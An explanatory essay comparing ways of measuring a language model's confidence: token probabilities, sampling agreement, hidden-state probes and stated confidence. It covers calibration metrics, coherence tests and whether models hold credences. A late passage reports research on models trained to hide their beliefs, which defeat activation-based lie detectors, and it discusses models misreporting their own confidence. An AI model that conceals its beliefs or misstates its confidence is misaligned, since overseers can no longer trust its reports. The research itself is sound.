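# Is a language model's internal confidence one construct or several?

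## What is a language model's confidence, and how is it measured?

A language model's confidence is a score for how sure the model is of an answer. Developers use these scores to decide when a model should decline a question or pass it to a person. Researchers also use them to judge honesty, since a model seems to misreport itself if it states near-certainty while its internal workings suggest doubt. Researchers cannot measure confidence directly, so they compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, how often its repeated answers agree, activity inside the network, or what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) observe that studies often treat these scores as interchangeable.

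Measures of a language model's confidence would be interchangeable if they measured one construct. In psychometrics, a construct is an attribute that nobody observes directly and that would explain why several measures rise and fall together. General intelligence, for example, would explain why people who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on arithmetic tests.

A confidence estimator is any procedure that turns a model's outputs or activations into a score for how sure the model is. Token probability, sampling consistency and hidden-state probes are internal estimators. Stated confidence is separate from these because it is the model's own report of how sure it is, and the honesty of that report is in question.

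### Tokens, temperature and hidden states

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the probabilities the model learned. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe how all the probability moves to the most likely token as T falls towards zero, and how the tokens approach equal probability as T grows. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens at a given step. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities,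 adds it to the text and repeats the computation, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The network passes the text through a stack of layers before it computes the logits. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token position, called the hidden state. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, has 36 layers, and each hidden state has 2,560 numbers.

One hypothetical example covers all the estimators. Someone asks a model ten times, at temperature 1, for the capital of Australia. Six answers name Canberra, which is correct, and four name Sydney. The model assigns a probability of 0.35 to the two-token string "Canberra", a total of 0.25 to other phrasings of that answer, such as "It's Canberra", and the remaining 0.40 to phrasings of Sydney. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer "Canberra" outputs 0.80. When asked how sure it is of that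 answer, the model writes 95%.

### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest internal estimator multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer s to a prompt x, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

P(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · … · p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x)

This is the sequence probability, and it applies to one exact string. In the example, the token "Can" might have a probability of 0.35 and "berra" a probability close to 1 after "Can", so the product is about 0.35. The score mixes doubt about the fact with variation in wording. A model that always named Canberra but split its probability over three phrasings would score low on each of them. Length also distorts the score, because each additional token multiplies it by a number below one.

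The usual remedy for length is to take the n-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

P(s | x)^(1/n), here √0.35 = 0.59

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this length normalisation an ad hoc solution, and *MARS* (2024) points out that the normalised scores no longer form a probability distribution over answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) states the assumption behind it, that longer answers are on average no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes roughly true. In the Canberra case, the root raises the score for a poor reason, because it gives the predictable "berra" as much weight as "Can", where the model chooses the city. If the vocabulary split the word into three tokens whose probabilities had the same product, the normalised score would be 0.70, so it is a coincidence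 that 0.59 is so close to the share of samples that name Canberra.

Both problems disappear in a multiple-choice test with lettered options, because the answer is a single token. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, describe the probability of the top option as the default score in that setting. Confidence is harder to measure in long mathematical solutions. According to *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, single-token probabilities in these solutions can be close to 1 and match accuracy poorly, while patterns over the whole solution are more informative.

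Token probability can also be used to have the model judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first sampled an answer, then showed the model the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". Their score, which they named P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the option "True". It applies to one proposed answer and is a single token's probability, however long that answer is. For the question about Australia's capital, an evaluator would run the query once with "Canberra" and once with "Sydney", and the two scores need not add up to one.

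Researchers disagree about how to classify P(True). *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) groups it with scores computed from output probabilities, while *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) groups it with verbalised confidence. Both classifications are defensible. P(True) is computed as a token probability, but it resembles a report because the token is a reply to a question about the model's own answer.

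### Agreement among samples

Sampling consistency measures how often a model gives answers with the same meaning, regardless of wording. The evaluator samples K answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and divides the size of a group by K. Six of the 10 answers mean Canberra, so its score is 0.60.

Grouping the answers is the difficult step. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question, and they use a smaller language model to check this. When they reviewed 300 generations by hand, that model was correct in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

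The same groups yield a measure of spread called semantic entropy. Its first step adds up the probabilities of all strings s that share a meaning c, and its second takes the entropy over meanings:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the strings s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x), summed over the meanings c

The first line gives a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 for Canberra and 0.40 for Sydney. The second gives an entropy of −(0.60 · ln 0.60 + 0.40 · ln 0.40) = 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). The entropy would be zero if every answer meant the same thing and 0.69 if two meanings were equally likely, so 0.67 is close to the maximum for two cities. Without the grouping, the two phrasings for Canberra would count as separate answers, and the entropy would rise to 1.08 nats because it would include uncertainty about phrasing.

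An evaluator who cannot see token probabilities can put the observed shares, 6/10 and 4/10, into the second formula. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used this discrete version for GPT-4, whose output probabilities and hidden states outsiders could not see at the time. The paper reports that the discrete version performs about as well as the full one. The paper's full version uses length-normalised probabilities, which can push the total for the groups above one, so it rescales them to sum to one.

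Ilia and Aziz separate scores that describe one response from scores that describe the whole distribution of responses. The share of 0.60 is the first kind, since it applies only to Canberra. The entropy of 0.67 nats is the second kind. It applies to the question as a whole and would be the same if six answers had named Sydney and four Canberra.

Both numbers also depend on how the answers are sampled. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and excluded the least likely tokens, while Ghosh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, so the shares in the two studies estimate slightly different distributions. Neither score detects a mistake that the model repeats every time. A model that had learned from its training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia would answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations,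 which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have changed them.

### Probes on hidden states

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for work on image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model, because they take readings and leave the model as it was. For a yes-or-no label the probe computes

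p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training uses examples with known labels y (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) to find the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, −Σ [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]. This penalty is large when the probe gives a high score to a wrong answer.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a set of 444 programming tasks and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Di Cicco then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the hidden state whether the model's program would pass its tests. To do this, Di Cicco put the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state on a common scale, compressed them to the directions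 that held 95% of their variance, fitted the probe on 80% of the tasks, and tested it on the rest. Over 50 random splits, when the probe compared a task the model would pass with one it would fail, it scored the first higher 88% of the time. The figure was 66% using prompt length alone, and 84% for the probe after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states. Prompt length alone therefore does not explain the probe's result, though a hidden state can carry other signs of difficulty.

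A probe's score can apply to a question or to a particular answer, depending on where the researcher reads the hidden state. The score applies to the question if it is read at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists, and to an answer if it is read at that answer's last token. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests both positions, and *LUMOS* (2026) trains its probe at the end of the answer, on one right and one wrong answer to each question. Kadavath and colleagues built a question-level score called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers per question and trained the whole model, with an added output, to predict the share that were correct.

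Probes at the two positions have different targets even when both learn "correctness". In the Canberra case, a perfect question-level probe would read 0.60, because six answers in ten are right. A perfect answer-level probe would read 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that, when a test pools many questions, a probe can succeed by recognising the hard ones. Kadavath and colleagues raise the same concern about P(IK), which might have learned only how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model knows.

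A probe's training labels matter as much as its position. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, regardless of whether they were correct. Some of the agreement between these probes and sampling consistency therefore comes from the training itself. Correctness labels add information from outside the model. If a probe trained on them is well calibrated, a reading of 0.80 means that, judging by the training examples, about 80% of answers with similar hidden states were right. The reading doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information.

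### Stated confidence

To measure stated confidence, a researcher only needs to question the model and read its reply. Ghosh and colleagues used three formats. The model gave a whole number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chose whether to answer or pass. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero.

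The third format implicitly sets a confidence threshold. A player with probability p of being right expects p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p exceeds two thirds. Suppose a model had a credence in Canberra (the degree of belief it would have if its beliefs were coherent) and tried to maximize its expected points. It would pass if its credence were 0.60 and answer if it were 0.80. The gap between the sampling share and the probe is therefore wide enough to reverse the decision.

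The wording of the request also determines whether the stated confidence is about an answer or a question. "How sure are you that the answer is Canberra?" is about a given answer. Kadavath and colleagues also tried "With what confidence could you answer this question?", which is about the question and doesn't require an answer. In both cases, the model produces the "95%" by the same process as the rest of its text. The "95%" is sampled text with its own token probability, and another sample might have been "90%".

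| Estimator | What the score attaches to | Access it needs | Canberra example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | One exact string | Token probabilities | 0.35 |
| Length-normalised probability | One exact string, averaged per token | Token probabilities | 0.59 |
| P(True) | A given answer | Token probabilities for a second prompt | – |
| Sampling consistency | A meaning | Repeated answers and a way to group them | 0.60 |
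| Semantic entropy | All the answers to a question | Repeated answers and a way to group them; token probabilities in the full version | 0.67 nats |
| Correctness probe | A question or a given answer, by position | Hidden states and labelled examples | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about | Text only | 0.95 |

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually judge a confidence estimator by comparing its scores with the correctness of many answers. One standard is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a score p perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions that receive p, the share that is correct equals p. Of a hundred answers scored at 0.8, eighty should be right. Since a finite test set may hold only one answer with any exact score, they sort the n answers into M bins by score and compute the expected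 calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean score in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. The result depends somewhat on the bins. In the data of Ghosh and colleagues, the probe's ECE is 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. Semantic entropy has no ECE of its own, because a number of nats is not a probability until someone converts it.

The other standard is discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing them without changing their order does not affect it. Across 30 combinations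 of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a classifier on hidden states.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the score c and the outcome y:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. The score is proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by stating anything other than their best estimate. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three terms:

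Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the answers by score. Let a꜀ be the share correct among answers with score c, and a the share correct overall (the base rate, in forecasting). Reliability is the average of (c − a꜀)² over all answers, so zero is the best value. Resolution is the average of (a꜀ − a)², which is larger when the groups' success rates differ more. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on the questions and the model's answers to them. Psychometricians use "reliability" for the repeatability of a score, and *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) avoids the clash by calling Murphy's term miscalibration. Other strictly proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes split in a similar way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended that result to outcomes with any finite number of possible values.

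Calibration alone establishes little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, 90% of an easy half and 50% of a hard half, and three forecasters receive its answers.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate, 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| States 0.90 for easy and 0.50 for hard questions | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
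| States 0.99 for easy and 0.95 for hard questions | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row ranks the answers exactly as well as the one above it, but has the worst Brier score of the three.

Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence signals on 842 questions put to small open models, which answered about 28% correctly. After calibration, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement among samples. But it also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It looked well calibrated because it stayed near the base rate, and Ghosh and colleagues liken it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

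A score can do well on both AUROC and ECE without distinguishing between right and wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and scored every answer only by the difficulty of its question. This estimator reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, but it would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score in the Australian case.

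For the same reason, we cannot use these measures to tell which of the numbers for Canberra is right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and each estimator groups them differently, so a sampling share of 0.60 and a probe reading of 0.80 could both come from perfectly calibrated estimators.

Five of the numbers in the example could be read as the probability that the answer is right: 0.35, 0.59, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. An evaluator who compares the stated 95% with the sampling share finds the model overconfident by 35 points, while one who compares it with the probe finds a gap of 15. If all five are noisy measurements of one underlying confidence, the evaluator can average them or pick the most precise, and the remaining gap measures how far the model misreports its confidence. But they may measure different things, namely the probability of one string (0.35), the typical probability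 of its tokens (0.59), the probability of one meaning (0.60), the success rate of answers with similar hidden states (0.80), and the figure the model writes when asked (0.95).

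## Would the estimators agree if a model had coherent beliefs?

Suppose a model has a credence c(m), its degree of belief that the answer with meaning m is correct. If a question has exactly one correct answer, coherence requires these credences to add up to one over all possible answers. The estimators can still differ from c(m) and from one another, because each matches c(m) only under a further condition.

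### When each estimator recovers the credence

Sampling consistency estimates g(m), the probability that a sampled answer means m. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, separate this quantity from the credence. The credence concerns which answer is true, while g(m) concerns which answer the software will draw. For any model, the share of samples that mean m approaches g(m) as the number of samples grows. It approaches the credence only if

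g(m) = c(m) for every meaning m

Matta and colleagues call this condition sampling faithfulness and observe that research on sampling consistency usually assumes it without saying so.

A model with coherent beliefs need not sample answers in proportion to those beliefs. If a forecaster is 80% sure of one answer and 20% sure of another, and gets a point for each correct reply, always giving the likelier answer scores 0.80 points per question on average. Answering in proportion to belief scores only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A coherent model that tried to be right would therefore always give the likelier answer, so its sampling share would be 1 even though it was only 80% sure.

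Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the reason to expect proportional answers. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the tokens that follow a given context, so a pretrained model spreads its probability over several answers. If that spread reflects doubt about the fact, sampling at temperature 1 recovers the credence. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that this temperature, with no tokens excluded, is the non-arbitrary choice because training typically uses it. Any other temperature distorts the shares. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two one-token answers, so a share of 0.80 becomes 0.94.

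The probability of a single string s with meaning m has two factors:

P(s | x) = g(m) · P(s | m, x)

The second factor is the probability of the wording given the meaning. It sums to one over all wordings of that meaning, so adding up their string probabilities gives g(m). Equating g(m) with the model's belief in m still requires sampling faithfulness.

An evaluator can also ask the model whether a proposition is true and read the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street look for a rule for converting this probability into a credence, using the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?". The probability of "Yes" alone is too low, since "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition. Adding the probabilities of all affirmative tokens still leaves some probability on irrelevant ones such as "triangle", so affirmations and denials don't sum to one. Dividing by their total fixes that, but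 it ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The result also changes with the wording of the question. P(True) avoids some of these problems by offering two fixed options, but it still measures credence only if the model chooses "True" in proportion to its credence.

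A correctness probe needs a different condition. With unlimited training data and enough flexibility, the probe that minimises cross-entropy outputs

q(h) = P(answer is correct | hidden state h)

This is the success rate among answers that share a hidden state. It equals the credence only if the model is calibrated within each group of such answers, not just on average. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 in each of its answers about history and chemistry, and is right about 85% of the history questions and 55% of the chemistry questions. If the two sets are the same size, the model is calibrated overall, but a probe that can distinguish the subjects will output 0.85 for history and 0.55 for chemistry.

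*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can forecast well by reversing everything he says, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. Training penalises the probe for its own errors, so, like the nephew, the probe corrects the model's mistakes about itself instead of reproducing them.

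If a model has access to its credence and reports it accurately, its stated confidence will match that credence, apart from sampling noise.

### How one credence can produce different scores

Sampling frequency no longer measures credence when a question has several correct answers. A model asked to name a prime number below ten might answer 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. The answer 7 then makes up 0.25 of the samples, although the model's credence that 7 is a correct answer may be close to 1. P(True) and a correctness probe can both give 7 a high score. Matta and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning.

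Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can sharpen the output distribution. If a reward depends on correct or well-liked answers, the best policy is to always give the answer most likely to earn it. That answer's sampling share then moves towards 1, while the model's credence in it doesn't change. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On samples of 200 questions per task, the AUROC of the sampling share fell from 0.59 to 0.50, which is chance. Sharpening could explain that fall, because answers with equal shares can't be ranked by them. It doesn't easily explain why the calibration error also fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325.

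Imitation affects every estimator. A model that predicts what people write may represent that Canberra is Australia's capital and still answer "Sydney" as often as people make that mistake. A probe may learn to detect common beliefs instead of truth if the two coincide in its training set. A model can also produce well-calibrated statements by imitating a calibrated speaker. Keeling and Street note that researchers who train models to express uncertainty have acknowledged this possibility.

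These effects can combine. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in one answer and 0.20 in its only rival, and post-training has squared the odds. The sampling share of the favoured answer is then 0.94. If the model words that answer in two equally likely ways, each string has a probability of 0.47. If answers with similar hidden states are right 65% of the time, the probe outputs 0.65. The model reports its credence accurately, as 80%. An evaluator would wrongly find 15 points of overconfidence when comparing this report with the probe, and 14 points of underconfidence when comparing it with the sampling share.

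Disagreement between the estimators therefore does not by itself refute the hypothesis that the model has a single credence for each question. But if that hypothesis can fit any set of scores, it can't be tested, so its defenders have to specify how each estimator distorts the credence. If each estimator's score is an increasing function of credence, and that function is the same for every question, the estimators will rank the questions alike. The number of phrasings, the number of correct answers and the popularity of a mistake vary from question to question, and this variation can change the ranking.

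### Testing whether the scores are coherent

So far the argument has assumed that the model has a coherent credence. Matta and colleagues tested the assumption with CoherenceBench, a set of measures they presented at a workshop in July 2026. It checks whether any single probability function could have produced a model's confidence scores. Three of its measures follow from the axioms of probability:

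- **Normalisation.** The scores for all the distinct answers to a question should add up to one.
- **Conjunction.** The score for a two-step question should equal the score for the first step times the score for the second step given the first.
- **Entailment.** If answering one question correctly entails answering another correctly, the first should not have the higher score.

Two more measures check whether scores stay the same when the question or the answer is paraphrased. The last two are calibration and discrimination.

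The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and up to 1,500 questions per test. Matta and colleagues compared stated confidence, a version of P(True), and the sampling share over 16 answers at temperature 0.5. Stated confidence and P(True) were nearly always close to certainty. The sum of the scores for the different answers to a question differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True), because several incompatible answers each received a score near 1. Such scores pass the conjunction test easily, because 1 is about equal to 1 × 1. The sampling share discriminated much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.56 and 0.60 for the other two, and its values sum to 1 by construction. It deviated from the product rule by 0.26 on average.

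The entailment test compared a full two-step question with its second step alone, after the model had received the correct answer to the first step. For example, the full question might ask where a film's director was born, while the second step would name the director and ask where that person was born. The second step alone should be easier, but its sampling share was lower on 31% of the pairs. Among five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points.

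If a model's beliefs were coherent and the estimator reported them faithfully, the scores would not violate the axioms. A violation therefore shows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which one. Matta and colleagues accept this and propose a rule for deciding: if an estimator's scores change little when a question is reworded but still violate the axioms, the violation is attributed to the model's beliefs. The sampling share does not meet this condition, because rewording a question changed its score by 0.16 on average. Their own rule therefore does not support their description of the 31% as a failure of the model.

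The temperature of 0.5 could also create violations where the credences are coherent. Suppose the harder question has a favourite answer with a credence of 0.50 and ten rivals with 0.05 each, while the easier one has a favourite with 0.55 and a single rival with 0.45. The harder question's favourite has the lower credence, as coherence requires. For one-token answers, halving the temperature changes the favourites' shares to 0.91 and 0.60, which reverses the order. Chance can also reverse the order, and the measure is above zero whenever the harder question has the higher share, even slightly. If the favourite had a true share of 0.60 in both questions, 16 samples of each would put the harder question ahead about 43% of the time. Matta and colleagues reply that violations grew when they used more samples, but that analysis used reworded questions, not entailment.

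The entailment itself is also flawed, because the sampling share groups replies by their final answer, which can be right even if the first step was wrong. A model might not know who directed a French film but be 95% sure that the director was born in France. After learning the director's name, which it barely recognises, it might be only 70% sure. This drop can be coherent, since new information can lower a credence. The 31% figure is therefore weak evidence against coherent beliefs, and better evidence that nobody should treat sampling shares at temperature 0.5 as coherent probabilities.

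Other findings against coherence mostly rely on what models report. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni in which models' reported credences broke basic axioms. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence, although such evidence should leave a coherent credence unchanged. In both cases, the reports may misrepresent the models' beliefs.

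### Is there a credence to measure?

Keeling and Street divide the question into three parts. They first ask what researchers mean when they attribute confidence to a model, and conclude that researchers generally mean it literally. The attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because they concern propositions about films and capitals, not only the next token. They also can't refer merely to useful numbers, because researchers say they want honest models, and honesty requires a distinction between the confidence a model has and the confidence it expresses.

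Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that such credences exist. Credences might explain how a model describes a room it has explored through text commands, but learned patterns in language might explain that too. Probes can predict from hidden states whether a statement is true, which shows that the states carry information about truth. But that information might not amount to belief, and even if it did, the model might not hold the belief with any particular degree of confidence. They also conclude that even if credences exist, the usual techniques may not track them, for the reasons above.

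Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the best evidence on the other side. They treat a belief as a hidden number that should predict many different responses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 responses at temperature 1, namely a numerical probability, two ratings of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions, including bets. Their model of a decision is

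log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β · log-odds(z), with β > 0

Here z is the belief, α and β are constants fitted for each type of decision, and the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A higher belief can therefore only make "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

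This evidence answers part of Keeling and Street's doubt. They took credences to be real mental states that cause behaviour, partly because researchers had not offered the consistent choices that a behavioural account of belief would require. Smolin and Wilder supply such choices. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers similar evidence, since larger models more often pass consistency checks on their answers to its questions about beliefs. A defender of the mentalist view can reply that good prediction doesn't prove that a mental state exists, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results. All 16 responses are also text, and the experiment doesn't test whether hidden states, token probabilities or agreement among samples track the same number.

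Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief may therefore belong to a model together with the text it has just produced. Suppose half the runs end with a credence of 0.90 in an answer and half with 0.30. The sampling share will be 0.60 even under perfect sampling faithfulness, while the model's stated confidence in any one conversation will match its credence there, at 90% or 30%. This dependence on earlier text could also explain some of the normalisation failures in CoherenceBench, where each stated confidence came from a conversation that had already settled on its own answer.

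Levinstein and Herrmann reject a common argument that models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next token. People who make this argument confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth because it helps them reproduce. A language model might likewise track the truth because it helps to predict text. Murray Shanahan later explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that his paper, which they had criticised, was not a defence of reductionism, and that the interesting questions concern how people should use words such as "belief".

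"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" raises doubts about whether probes measure a model's beliefs. It reports that an earlier team's probes, rebuilt on the model LLaMA 30b, classified scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. It reached only 53% to 60% after the original statements and negations from another subject were added to the training data. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original examples but not in the negated ones.

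They also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe, without labels, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. To stop the probe from giving 0.5 to both, the method adds a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability. The penalty is 0.16 for the pair 0.60 and 0.40, but 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards certainty whatever the model's credence. Coherence cannot identify truth either, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to one.

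One reply is that the failures are specific to particular probes. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that more varied training statements would help. Researchers can also choose statements on which truth and popular opinion differ, and can change the hidden state to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) builds such checks into four requirements. An internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate where the model should know the answer, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. To test whether the model uses a representation, a researcher could alter the one for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and check whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. Each requirement can be met to a greater or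 lesser degree, and none is sufficient alone. Coherence need not be perfect, since human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many theories of belief require no particular internal representation, but they look inside the model because they consider its behaviour too limited to reveal its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that premise, though not for a model that conceals its beliefs. Such a model could give 16 answers that all fit a belief it does not hold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. The detectors based on activations or token probabilities performed much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did well (balanced accuracy 0.82), but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.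 Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Uncertainty from ignorance and from the question

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. A model may have a credence of 0.50 that a particular team won an obscure match because it never learned the result, and a credence of 0.50 that a fair coin will land heads because nobody could predict the toss any better. Repeated samples from the model look the same in both cases.

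One way to separate the two is to compare several versions of a model:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each version + disagreement between versions

For the coin, every version gives 50:50, so the first term on the right accounts for the whole total of 0.69 nats. For the match, one version might be certain that one team will win and another version certain that the other will, which gives the same total but puts all of it in the second term. The distinction is harder to apply in conversation, because ambiguity looks like a property of the question even though the model can remove it by asking the user what they meant.

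Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, instead separate the uncertainty that comes from the wording of the prompt, from gaps in the model's knowledge, and from random sampling. They vary one source at a time, by rewording the question five ways, using five versions of the model with slightly different additional training, or drawing five samples from one model, and compute the semantic entropy of the answers. On trivia questions, entropy over samples predicted errors best for Llama 3 8B, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.71 for rewording. For Gemma 3 27B, rewording did better, at 0.76 against 0.64 for sampling. Disagreement between versions predicted errors no better than chance for either model. Gaps in knowledge may still cause errors that this measure misses, because versions of the same base model may share its mistakes. Gemma, for example, consistently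 named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first.

Taparia and colleagues' categories also depend on how one interprets the model. When Gemma chose its most likely token at each step, it correctly named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in an Addams Family cartoon, but with random sampling it sometimes named Ted Cassidy. The researchers attribute the Cassidy answers to sampling, but under sampling faithfulness the same answers would be evidence of a real credence in Cassidy. They also attribute changes under rewording to ambiguous input, although the rewordings preserve the meaning. CoherenceBench counts such changes as a fault in the estimator.

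The estimators would mix these sources differently even in an ideal model. The table assumes that the model answers in proportion to its credence, that its credences are calibrated, and that each split is even.

| Situation | One string's probability | Sampling share | P(True) | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not know which of two answers is right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
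| The model knows that two answers are both right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The question has two readings, the model knows the answer to each, and the answer key accepts one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1, depending on how the model reads the second prompt | 0.5 |
| The model knows the answer and words it in two ways | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four estimators agree only when the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Their agreement in an experiment therefore depends partly on how many questions are ambiguous or have several correct answers.

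## How can one test whether several measures share one construct?

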